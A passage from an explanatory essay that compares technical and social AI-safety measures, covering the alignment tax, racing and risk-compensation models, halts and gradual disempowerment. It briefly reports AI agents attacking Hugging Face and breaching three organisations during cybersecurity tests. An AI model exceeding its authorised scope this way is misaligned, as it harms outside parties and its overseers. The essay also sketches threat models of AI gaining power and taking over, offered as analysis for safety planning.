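With a tenfold advantage over ten years, the exponent is 90*g*. A growth rate of 4%, which is generous for the world economy, gives a factor of 37. A return of 7.7%, closer to what investors might hope for, gives about 1,000. If 1% of the world's resources began in unsafe systems, that share would reach 23% after a decade at Christiano's lower figure and 91% at his higher one. With an advantage of only 10%, the factor is between 1.04 and 1.08, and the share would still be about 1% after ten years.

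Society can respond by preventing people from investing in unsafe systems. If it stopped everyone, the size of the gap between safe and unsafe systems would not matter. But a larger gap makes prevention harder, because people gain more by breaking the rules, governments have less time to react, and a handful of rule-breakers can do serious damage.

If safe AI systems are only slightly less efficient than unsafe ones, Christiano expects informal pressure to do much to discourage the unsafe ones. Researchers and engineers would rather work on projects they think are good for humanity, so safe projects would get better staff and tools. Regulation in the countries with the most efficient AI might also be enough to handle a modest gap, without a worldwide agreement. If unsafe systems were many times more efficient, he would be surprised if international coordination were strong enough to keep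 people from using them, and he compares the task to nuclear disarmament.

He guesses that society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. If so, raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10% to 90% is worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%, because a society facing a tenfold gap would probably fail anyway. Raising it from 90% to 100% matters less, since society can probably handle the remaining gap.

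The arithmetic supports the two ends of this guess better than the middle. A twofold gap would multiply the relative influence of unsafe resources by 1.5 to 2.2 in a decade, and it's hard to say whether governments would cope with that. The model also describes a slow leak of resources. It would not fit a system that seized control of a country's infrastructure, and Christiano warns that it may not fit many unsafe systems.

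In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared a misaligned system to a bad employee and asked the listener to imagine ten bad employees for every human. He said social arrangements might still keep them in check, but a society that relies on such arrangements has put itself in a really bad position.

Christiano makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from attracting little interest to far surpassing people within days or weeks. The first developer might then take over the world before anyone else caught up. With no rivals to coordinate with, a safe but inefficient system might be good enough. A system with a tenth of the efficiency might need ten weeks to take over instead of one, which matters only if a competitor is close behind. Someone who expects this scenario should care more about getting safe systems from 0.001% efficiency to 10%. Christiano thinks it unlikely.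 It would also leave everyone else dependent on the first developer's goodwill, which is the danger Dewey meant when he worried that a winner might misuse its advantage.

### Lowering the safety cost or paying it

The gap in Christiano's model is a form of what many researchers call the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this tax as the drop in a model's score on general tasks after safety training. Under that definition, a method can have a low tax while doing almost nothing for safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this problem by first fixing the level of safety, then defining the tax as the capability a model loses in reaching that level, or the amount of training compute that loss is worth.

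Researchers disagree about whether safety training must reduce a model's general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as an inevitable result of safety training, and cites an experiment in which better safety went with larger losses of general ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies measure different parts of the trade-off, and that together they don't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable.

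*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) turned up the same alignment setting on two small models, and their abilities changed by different amounts. On a Llama model, a truthfulness score rose by about 7 points, a school mathematics score fell by about 2, and a score on a broad test of knowledge rose slightly. On a Qwen model, truthfulness rose by about 5 points and mathematics fell by nearly 17. So it makes little sense to speak of *the* alignment tax, even for a single method. These results also come from making small chatbots better behaved, so we can learn little from them about what would be lost by making a system safe if it could deceive the people checking it.

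The machine-learning researcher David Krueger points out that keeping a human in the loop to approve what an AI system does will become very expensive. In *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), he adds that safety from extinction is a common good. A company that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to pay.

There are therefore two ways to get developers to use safer systems. Engineers can reduce the money, effort or performance that developers give up for safety, or social measures can make developers more willing to give these up. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes the first approach. Its method adds synthetic text to the data on which developers already train their models. This requires no new algorithms and seems to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques with these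 advantages. A law that made companies liable for accidents would make them more willing to accept the sacrifices safety requires, since unsafe systems would become expensive too.

A technical measure and a law can work together even when each would look like a failure alone. Suppose the safe version of a system costs 15% more than the unsafe version, and companies will pay up to 5% extra for safety. If engineers cut the extra cost to 10%, no company switches. If a liability law instead raises what companies will pay to 12% extra, no company switches either, because the safe version still costs 15% more. With both measures, every company switches, because the extra cost is 10% and they will pay up to 12%. Either measure would be enough alone if it were stronger, such as a law that raised what companies will pay to 20% extra or a technique that cut the extra cost to 4%.

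People also speak of "minimising" the alignment tax when they mean refusing to pay it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) claims that American and Chinese developers are minimising the tax to gain speed, and cites as evidence that major laboratories have shut down safety teams. Closing a safety team saves money, but it doesn't reduce the tax for a given level of safety, and it may keep the tax high because the team might have found a way to lower it.

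### What the next improvement is worth

With some invented numbers, we can use Christiano's model to compare projects. Suppose that when advanced AI arrives, the gap between safe and unsafe systems will be small, medium or large, and that society is much more likely to cope with a small gap than a large one.

| Gap | Probability of this gap | Chance that society copes | Contribution to a safe outcome |
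|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Large | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | | **0.445** |

Technical work changes how likely each size of gap is. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from a large gap to a medium one raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.05) = 0.035. Moving 10 points from medium to small raises it by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.05. Social measures change how likely society is to cope with a gap. Raising the chance of coping with a medium gap from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

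With these numbers, the social measure is better than one technical project and worse than the other. A funder who asked only whether technical or social work was better would miss this. Technical progress is worth most where narrowing the gap most improves society's ability to cope, and a social measure is worth most if it helps with the gap we are most likely to face. The calculation leaves out costs. If moving 10 points from medium to small cost twice as much as the social measure, the social measure would be the better buy.

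The projects also change each other's value. If engineers first move 10 percentage points of probability from large gaps to medium ones, a medium gap has a probability of 0.5, and the same social measure adds 0.05 instead of 0.04. If they move 10 points from medium to small, a medium gap has a probability of only 0.3, and the measure adds 0.03. Technical success can therefore make a law more useful if it makes hopeless situations manageable, or less useful if it makes manageable ones easy.

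All of this assumes that developers don't respond to safer systems by taking more risks elsewhere, which is known as risk compensation.

### When success takes both, and when either will do

The ranking can also flip depending on how success on one side is related to success on the other. Suppose technical work has a 0.5 chance of success, social measures have a 0.4 chance, and the two are independent.

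| | Chance of a safe outcome | Gain from adding 0.1 to technical success | Gain from adding 0.1 to social success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Either is sufficient | 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

If a safe outcome requires both technical work and social measures to succeed, improving technical work helps only when social measures succeed, which happens 40% of the time. Improving social measures helps only when technical work succeeds, which happens 50% of the time, so the funder should support social measures, the weaker side. If either is enough, improving technical work helps only when social measures fail, which happens 60% of the time, while improving social measures helps only when technical work fails, which happens 50% of the time. The funder should then support technical work, the stronger side.

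Nobody knows for certain which structure is right, but a funder can weight each by its probability. Because technical success has a 0.5 chance here, the social gain is 0.05 under both structures. The technical gain falls from 0.06 to 0.04 as the funder becomes more confident that both kinds of success are necessary. The two gains are equal when the funder thinks it 50% likely that a safe outcome requires both. Two funders who agreed about every project's chance of success could therefore still make opposite choices if they disagreed about the structure.

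Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a race between governments could both ruin a treaty and leave engineers no time to finish their work. In the extreme case, social measures would succeed only where technical work also succeeded. If either were sufficient for safety, the chance of a safe outcome would then be 0.5 instead of 0.7. Raising social success from 0.4 to 0.5 would add nothing, because a second safeguard helps only if it can work when the first has failed.

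Different risks call for different combinations of technical and social measures. In the DeepMind team's example, an attacker switches to a competitor without safeguards, so society needs both the safeguard and a way to get every company to install it. Misalignment, by contrast, might need no law at all if engineers made safe systems as cheap and capable as unsafe ones. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has accordingly estimated the risk separately for different levels of political will.

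### Would safe and efficient AI be enough?

Christiano claims that if people can build AI that is both safe and efficient, they have dealt with the most serious concerns about AI risk, however badly society coordinates. The claim depends on whether anything terrible could happen when every system does what its user wants.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify delegation to AI by the number of people and systems involved. In the simplest case, one person or well-organised institution delegates a task to one AI system. They note that most technical research on catastrophic AI risk had concentrated on this case, but argue that it would soon give way to many people delegating to many systems. Once a powerful system worked, outsiders would want a share in controlling it, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The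 creators could also sell copies for profit, and other laboratories would reproduce its capabilities.

In one of their scenarios, a research group runs an AI system that manages machine-learning projects online and lacks some important ability. Another group publishes an algorithm as open-source software. The system finds the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability, and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Nobody had tried to align the combined system. Christiano could answer that a system liable to change in this way was never safe in his sense. But the scenario shows that testing a system in isolation may not establish that it's safe.

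Their more direct challenge concerns systems that work as intended. They ask us to imagine that half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but industry might pollute the planet faster than anyone could respond, or people might use their speed to seize power. Giving everyone a powerful, obedient AI could have similar effects.

Critch and Krueger leave open whether people would respond in time. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. That is mildly encouraging, but 14 years might be far too long for AI. A less hopeful example is the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which resulted from interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms. The crash is closer to the speed at which AI problems might develop, but it was nothing like an existential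 catastrophe. Critch and Krueger conclude that researchers should prepare technical solutions for settings with many people and many AI systems before the world needs them. So even if they are right that aligning one system with one user is not enough, part of the remedy may be more technical research of a different kind.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises a different objection. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people. People influence them by voting and boycotting, and less visibly through their labour. About 60% of America's national income goes to labour, so many people have money to spend, and companies make what those people want. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

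If AI does this work better and more cheaply, those reasons disappear. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Governments draw their revenue from AI profits, somewhat as oil states live on oil, so they have less need to please their citizens. People may stay rich for a while as they lose influence, but eventually they may be unable to secure even land, energy and food. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. The loss of influence would be permanent, so it would count as an existential catastrophe.

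The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, it solves the problem of income, but it makes citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them for money. Limits on the use of AI give up some of its benefits, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

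This objection bears on Christiano's standard for technical success. He says that in the long run an efficient system must need almost no human labour, because human involvement becomes relatively more expensive as AI gets cheaper. A system that meets this standard would remove society's dependence on people. Better alignment would help users keep control of their own systems, but most people might own very little AI. A company's AI could be perfectly aligned with the company and still leave everyone else without bargaining power.

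A good reply on Christiano's behalf is that people with safe and capable AI advisers could see the danger coming and use those advisers to negotiate a way out. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that represent people's interests. This would work only if people acted before they lost the power to do so, and no experiment can settle whether they would. The historical evidence is mostly analogies, such as oil states, where people are still indispensable in other ways.

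*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could be wrong if a declining society couldn't keep building chip factories and power stations. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that machines would run those too, but the machines would have to be able to do so before human institutions start to fail.

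These objections lower the chance that alignment is sufficient, but they don't make it less necessary, since a society that can't control its AI systems has no chance of controlling the economy they run. How much they lower that chance is a matter of judgement, and some judgements are extreme. Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

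### Carlsmith's three factors

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, divides the task differently. In Christiano's model, people know which systems are unsafe and choose whether to use them anyway. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, adds the possibility that they don't know. He names three factors that help a civilisation avoid losing control of AI:

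- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. It includes better control of what AI systems are motivated to do, restrictions on what they can do, and stronger defences in the outside world.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development would be, for instance through capability tests and safety cases.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it, whether through a developer's own caution, limits on computing power, or agreements between governments.

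He gives the example of explorers in a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. A heat lamp can melt the slime safely (safety progress), a flashlight shows where it is (risk evaluation), and the explorers have to be able to stand still until they've cleared the way (capability restraint).

Safety progress is mostly technical and capability restraint is mostly social, but both depend on risk evaluation. Suppose a developer can safely handle systems up to level 7 on some capability scale and is about to build one at level 8. Engineers could extend the safe range to 8, or the developer could stop at 7. But if tests wrongly indicate that the safe range already extends to 9, even a conscientious developer will build the level 8 system without taking either precaution.

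Stopping in time requires both a warning and a developer willing to act on it, so the chances multiply, as in the earlier cases that require both. If there's a 0.8 chance that a developer would stop on a clear warning, but only a 0.5 chance that its tests would give one, the chance of stopping in time is 0.4. Raising the chance of a warning by 0.1 through better tests adds 0.08, while raising the developer's willingness to stop by 0.1 adds only 0.05. If the developer would ignore most warnings, improving its willingness adds more. One reckless developer is also enough to undo the caution of the rest, so both the tests and the willingness to stop have to be reliable across the whole industry.

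Carlsmith also separates how difficult alignment is from how well people respond. People can discover the difficulty but can't change it. In the example with three gaps, the 0.3 probability of a large gap reflects both. Part of it exists because some research hasn't been done yet, and doing that research can reduce that part. The rest reflects the possibility that safe systems will remain expensive whatever anyone does. If most of the 0.3 comes from that possibility, engineers may be unable to move 10 points out of the "large" row however hard they try, and restraint becomes relatively more valuable.

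### What a halt would leave unsolved

Technical success might not be sufficient, and neither might the most ambitious social measure, an effective worldwide halt. A halt would stop anyone from building a more dangerous system, however large the gap between safe and unsafe ones. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports preparing for such restraint and thinks even a few years of it could help a great deal. But researchers would still have to use that time to learn how to align a powerful system.

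A halt is also unlikely to last. Governments can monitor large data centres, but better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI. Carlsmith cites an estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader after about 3.3 halvings, or 26 months. With a hundredth of the computing power, it would need about four and a half years. Algorithmic progress might slow during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that do research might speed it up again.

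Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think present-day researchers aren't intelligent enough to solve alignment, and want a halt to AI development long enough to produce people who are. Carlsmith expects most methods of enhancing human intelligence to take more than a decade, which is longer than he thinks a halt would last. He prefers to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, under close supervision. The agreement would then have to leave researchers enough computing power and sufficiently capable models, which would make it harder to police.

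Somebody must also decide when development can resume. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's safety case and keep its trade secrets confidential. Between rivals such as the United States and China, each side's inspectors would need to see the most sensitive details of the other's systems, and either government might pass those details to a secret project. Carlsmith regards this as a serious obstacle to cooperation. A pause by a single company, such as OpenAI's in 2026, avoids this problem but doesn't stop anyone else's development.

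Other dangers would continue in the meantime. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve in the first few years if researchers are making progress. During a halt to development, companies could also still install the systems they already have, so some of the displacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue.

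A few advocates of a halt conclude that people worried about AI should give up technical work and campaign for a ban. Carlsmith disagrees, though his reasons deserve scrutiny because he works for a company that a ban would put out of business. He grants that campaigning alone would make sense for someone highly confident that humanity will survive only if a ban lasts several decades, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident. The estimates of algorithmic progress also suggest that such a ban would be very hard to enforce. If a halt lasts three or four years, its outcome will depend largely on what alignment researchers have learned by then.

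## Can competition cancel out a safety advance?

When engineers make an AI system safer, its developer can keep all the extra safety or give up some of it to make the system more powerful. Giving some up is called risk compensation. Drivers with seatbelts and cyclists with helmets may also take more risks, though usually not enough to cancel the benefit. AI companies are more tempted than cyclists to do this, because a more powerful system may win them a market.

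### The safety-performance tradeoff

In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe wrote a working paper that models whether competition can cancel out a safety advance. Modeling Cooperation, a group that studies competition over AI, worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app. The group's introduction to the app imagines that researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every company and government. It then asks why the systems that companies deploy a few years later are as risky as ever.

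The model starts with a curve that gives the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A developer can move along the curve, accepting more risk for more performance. A safety advance shifts the curve, and its direct effect is that a system with the same performance is less dangerous. Risk compensation occurs if the developer then moves along the new curve to a more powerful and riskier system.

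Suppose an advance halves the risk at every performance level, and a developer has been running a 10% risk of disaster. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the developer does after the advance | Risk that level used to carry | Risk it carries now |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same performance | 10% | 5% |
| Moves to a more powerful system | 20% | 10% |
| Moves to a still more powerful system | 24% | 12% |

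A simple formula shows how the whole gain can disappear. Label each performance level by the risk *x* that it carried before the advance, and let *f* be the fraction of the risk that remains afterwards. Suppose that reaching level *x* is worth *x*^(1/9) to a developer that avoids disaster. The developer's expected gain is then

*x*^(1/9) × (1 − *fx*),

which is highest when *fx* = 0.1. So the developer always picks the level at which the remaining risk is 10%, however good the advance. Before the advance (*f* = 1) that is the 10% level, and after it (*f* = 0.5) it is the level that used to carry 20%. If the proportional gain from each further step shrank at higher levels, the developer would give back only part of the advance. If it grew, the developer could end up at 12%.

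Performance has a ceiling, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose the most powerful system anyone can build carried a 30% risk before the advance. A reckless developer that was already building it can't raise performance any further, so halving the risk takes it from 30% to 15%. The careful developer in the example can still raise performance, so its risk stays at 10% until an advance has removed two thirds of the most powerful system's risk. At that point it reaches the boundary, and further safety progress reduces its risk. An advance that removed four fifths of the most powerful system's risk would leave the careful developer at 6%.

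Small safety advances may therefore help least where companies are already fairly careful, so a funder who hopes to make those companies safer may need a large advance. The careful developer is still safer than the reckless one after the halving, at 10% compared with 15%. An advance may help more at a company reckless enough to sit at the boundary, but such a company may not bother to adopt it.

In the 12% case, an advance leaves the world more dangerous than before. According to Modeling Cooperation, this can happen only if the advance works at all levels of performance and one particular mathematical formula determines who wins the competition. The group calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is highly unlikely in practice. Real safety techniques often fail the first condition, since a method that works on today's models may stop working on more capable ones.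 In the other direction, the model leaves out the possibility that a safety advance encourages researchers to push the boundary outward, in which case even the reckless developer would lose some of its gain.

### How much a race might take back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the loss. In its model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The company that reaches more capable AI sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. The model starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field within 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.

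Gan then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise the share of computing power that goes into capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. In the table above, a developer that lost 30% of its gain this way would end up at 6.5% instead of 5%.

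The companies race because delay costs each of them much more than it costs the industry. Gan measures the benefit of waiting by how much another month reduces the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly danger. A company accepts another month only if the reduction is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%. If the companies chose a common pace together, they would accept any month that cut the hazard by 0.25%, a hurdle 33 times lower. They would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

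The risk also depends on how many companies are racing. Gan's calculation gives a 53% chance of catastrophe with two companies and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a critical number of companies above which they all race, even though each expects to be worse off as a result.

All of Gan's figures are illustrative. The 75% is somebody's judgement, and Gan set *κ* so that the model would reproduce companies spending half their computing power on capability research. That choice partly explains why the prize dominates the formula. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, and better safety research still lowers the risk in every case Gan reports.

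Losing even part of a technical gain to competition could change a funder's ranking. In the earlier example with small, medium and large gaps between safe and unsafe AI, the better technical project added 0.05 to the chance of a safe outcome and the social measure added 0.04. If racing cancelled 26–34% of the technical gain, the project would add only 0.033–0.037, less than the social measure.

But competition can also reduce the benefit of some social measures. Suppose a law made every company in Gan's model spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%. The companies would respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit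 how fast they may develop AI, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Risk compensation depends on whether a measure limits speed as well as adding safety, not on whether engineers or legislators produced it.

### When safety research slows the race

Better safety research can also make companies less willing to race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and can see each other's progress. Safety research makes AI safe up to a certain level of capability, which rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible only if the more advanced firm exceeds that level. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does.

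If the danger above the safe level is a constant *λ*, the result depends on two thresholds:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms cannot sustain a safe pace, and they race;
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever no longer makes sense even against a rival that does so, and a safe pace can hold;
- in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

In this example table, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.3, and only the pace of safety research changes.

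| Speed of safety research (*g*) | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | What firms do when *λ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Race |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Race or keep to the safe pace |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Can keep to the safe pace |

A firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up the difference between full speed and *g*. That loss is large when safety research is slow, but when safety research is nearly as fast as capability research could be, the loss is so small that avoiding it is hardly worth risking disaster.

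The same model also produces something like risk compensation. If *g* stays at 0.8 and the danger *λ* falls by half to 0.15, firms that might have kept to the safe pace now race. The effect of a safety advance therefore depends on what it makes safer. A containment method lowers *λ* by making it less disastrous to run a system nobody knows how to align, which encourages racing. An alignment method that works on more capable systems raises the safe level, and a steady supply of such methods discourages racing. This is an argument for funding alignment research that keeps up with capabilities, though a real advance may have some of both effects.

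In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms need to see each other's progress. If a company can hide its best models until it deploys them, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can then sustain a safe pace only if the delay before deployment is short enough. The model also has only two firms, and it treats the speed of safety research as given, although companies decide how much to spend on that research.

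### States that would rather risk disaster than lose

Governments may care about winning for reasons other than profit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. The posted draft is marked preliminary, so its details may have changed.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both sides −1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* the enmity between the states and set it between 0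 and 1, so losing is bad but a shared disaster is worse.

Whether a safety advance raises or lowers the chance of disaster can depend on enmity. Suppose a state is sure to lose if it waits and sure to win if it deploys without a disaster. Its payoff is −*e* if it waits, where *e* is its enmity, and −*d* on average if it deploys with a risk *d* of disaster, so it deploys if *d* is less than *e*. Now suppose researchers cut the risk from 35% to 25%. If enmity is 0.3, the state would have waited before but now deploys, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to 25%. If enmity is 0.6, the state would have deployed anyway, so the chance falls from 35% to 25%.

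The full model behaves in a similar way. In a worked example with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states hold back if the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%. Between about 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind holds back. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions make the race safer, because neither state is holding back any longer.

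Higher enmity raises this threshold, so safety research starts to reduce the overall risk sooner. But Stafford and colleagues find that reducing enmity never raises the overall risk in their model, whatever the other conditions, while a safety advance can. Better relations do make it more likely that the next small safety advance will raise the risk, because friendlier states have more restraint to lose.

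A net rise in risk looks less unusual in this model than on the tradeoff curve, where it was an unlikely special case. This is partly because states here choose among a few distinct versions, so a small change in risk can cause a big change in what they deploy. With a continuous range of versions, they might respond more gradually. Stafford and colleagues also assume that both sides know the risks. If a government believed that a 35% risk was 10%, it would already be deploying, so reducing the true risk would only help.

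They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the risk has fallen a long way, or make the less powerful versions safer instead. The second suggestion is easier to follow, because to know whether to withhold a result, researchers would have to know how close a rival is to deploying, which governments try to keep secret.

They also find that a state that has fallen behind may gamble on its technology if enmity is high and the technology has a decent chance of winning. In that case, the risk falls if the state catches up. A state too far behind to have any hope doesn't try.

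### An experiment with human racers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a test of whether people behave like this. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a £2 prize, which was split if they tied.

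A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices |
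|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction.

Cutting the maximum from 90% to 60% was a kind of safety advance, and players didn't respond by taking more risk. Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit. At the average rates in the table, a winner's chance of a setback would be about 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. If the 10% group had played like the 60% group, its figure would have been 5.6%. By this rough calculation, riskier play cancelled about 3% of the safety gain, far less than it does among the companies in Gan's model.

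Even that comparison is unreliable, because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing how the others had played, and recruited different people for it. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When they controlled for such differences and looked at choices after the first round, the groups did not differ significantly.

The clearest finding was that people copied their opponents. In one of the regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The paper's title stresses falling behind, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. Being ahead went with safer play when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being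 ahead went with slightly less safe play. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't establish causation.

We can infer little from the experiment about how large companies or states would behave. The prize was £2, the session took about 20 minutes, and a setback hurt only the winner. An AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and bystanders, so a company that ignored that harm might take more risk than these players did. On the other hand, directors and lawyers might restrain a company, and its staff can object or resign. Every player in the experiment also had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from Unsafe paying better.

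### Do safeguards hand the lead to reckless companies?

So far the developers have adopted the safety advance and then decided what to do with it. Some people who favour more policy work argued in 2026 that reckless companies won't adopt it at all. Their argument has four premises:

- Companies with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models to do research.
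- Careful companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong campaigning and policy work, careful companies will adopt more new safeguards than reckless ones.

If all this is true, each new safeguard slows the careful companies, the reckless ones pull ahead, and their lead then grows by itself. The leading company would be most likely to be reckless in a world with strong safety research and weak governance. Funders should therefore put more money into lobbying and policy, even if they have to take it from research.

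The premise that a lead grows by itself is plausible but unproven. AI that speeds up AI research would favour whoever has the best AI. But a company that is behind can learn from what the leader publishes, hire its staff and copy its products. Advocates of the argument concede that the leading companies had similar capabilities in 2026 despite their different attitudes to safety, but they expect this to change.

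Careful companies lose time if they run long tests or have to retrain a model that fails one, and they lose money if they turn down profitable contracts. But some safeguards, such as the method in *Alignment Pretraining*, take so little time and money that a company using them would hardly fall behind. A safeguard that makes a system more reliable might even win customers.

Reckless companies are more dangerous, but it's easy to misjudge which companies are reckless. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published detailed safety policies, yet OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

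Uneven adoption also depends on cost. Reckless companies have little reason to refuse a safeguard that costs them almost nothing, but they have strong reason to refuse an expensive one, and only a law or some other pressure is likely to change their minds. The argument from uneven adoption is therefore sound for expensive safeguards but weak as an objection to technical research in general, since much of that research aims to make safeguards cheaper. It is also a good objection to funding a costly new test without doing anything to get reluctant companies to use it.

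The conclusion has a further gap. A reckless leader is more likely in this scenario, but the outcome may still be safer. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to take the lead, and that the leader's conduct decides everything. The careful company would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and the reckless one 20%, so the overall risk is 15%. Now a new safeguard halves the careful company's risk to 5%, but slows it down enough to reduce its chance of leading to 40%. The overall risk becomes

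0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%.

The safeguard still helps a little. It does harm only if the careful company's chance of leading falls below one in three. A larger slowdown would cause that, and then a law binding both companies would be worth far more than the safeguard alone.

### What companies gave up in 2026

Companies' actions in 2026 are better evidence of how much safety they will pay for than any of these models, though harder to interpret.

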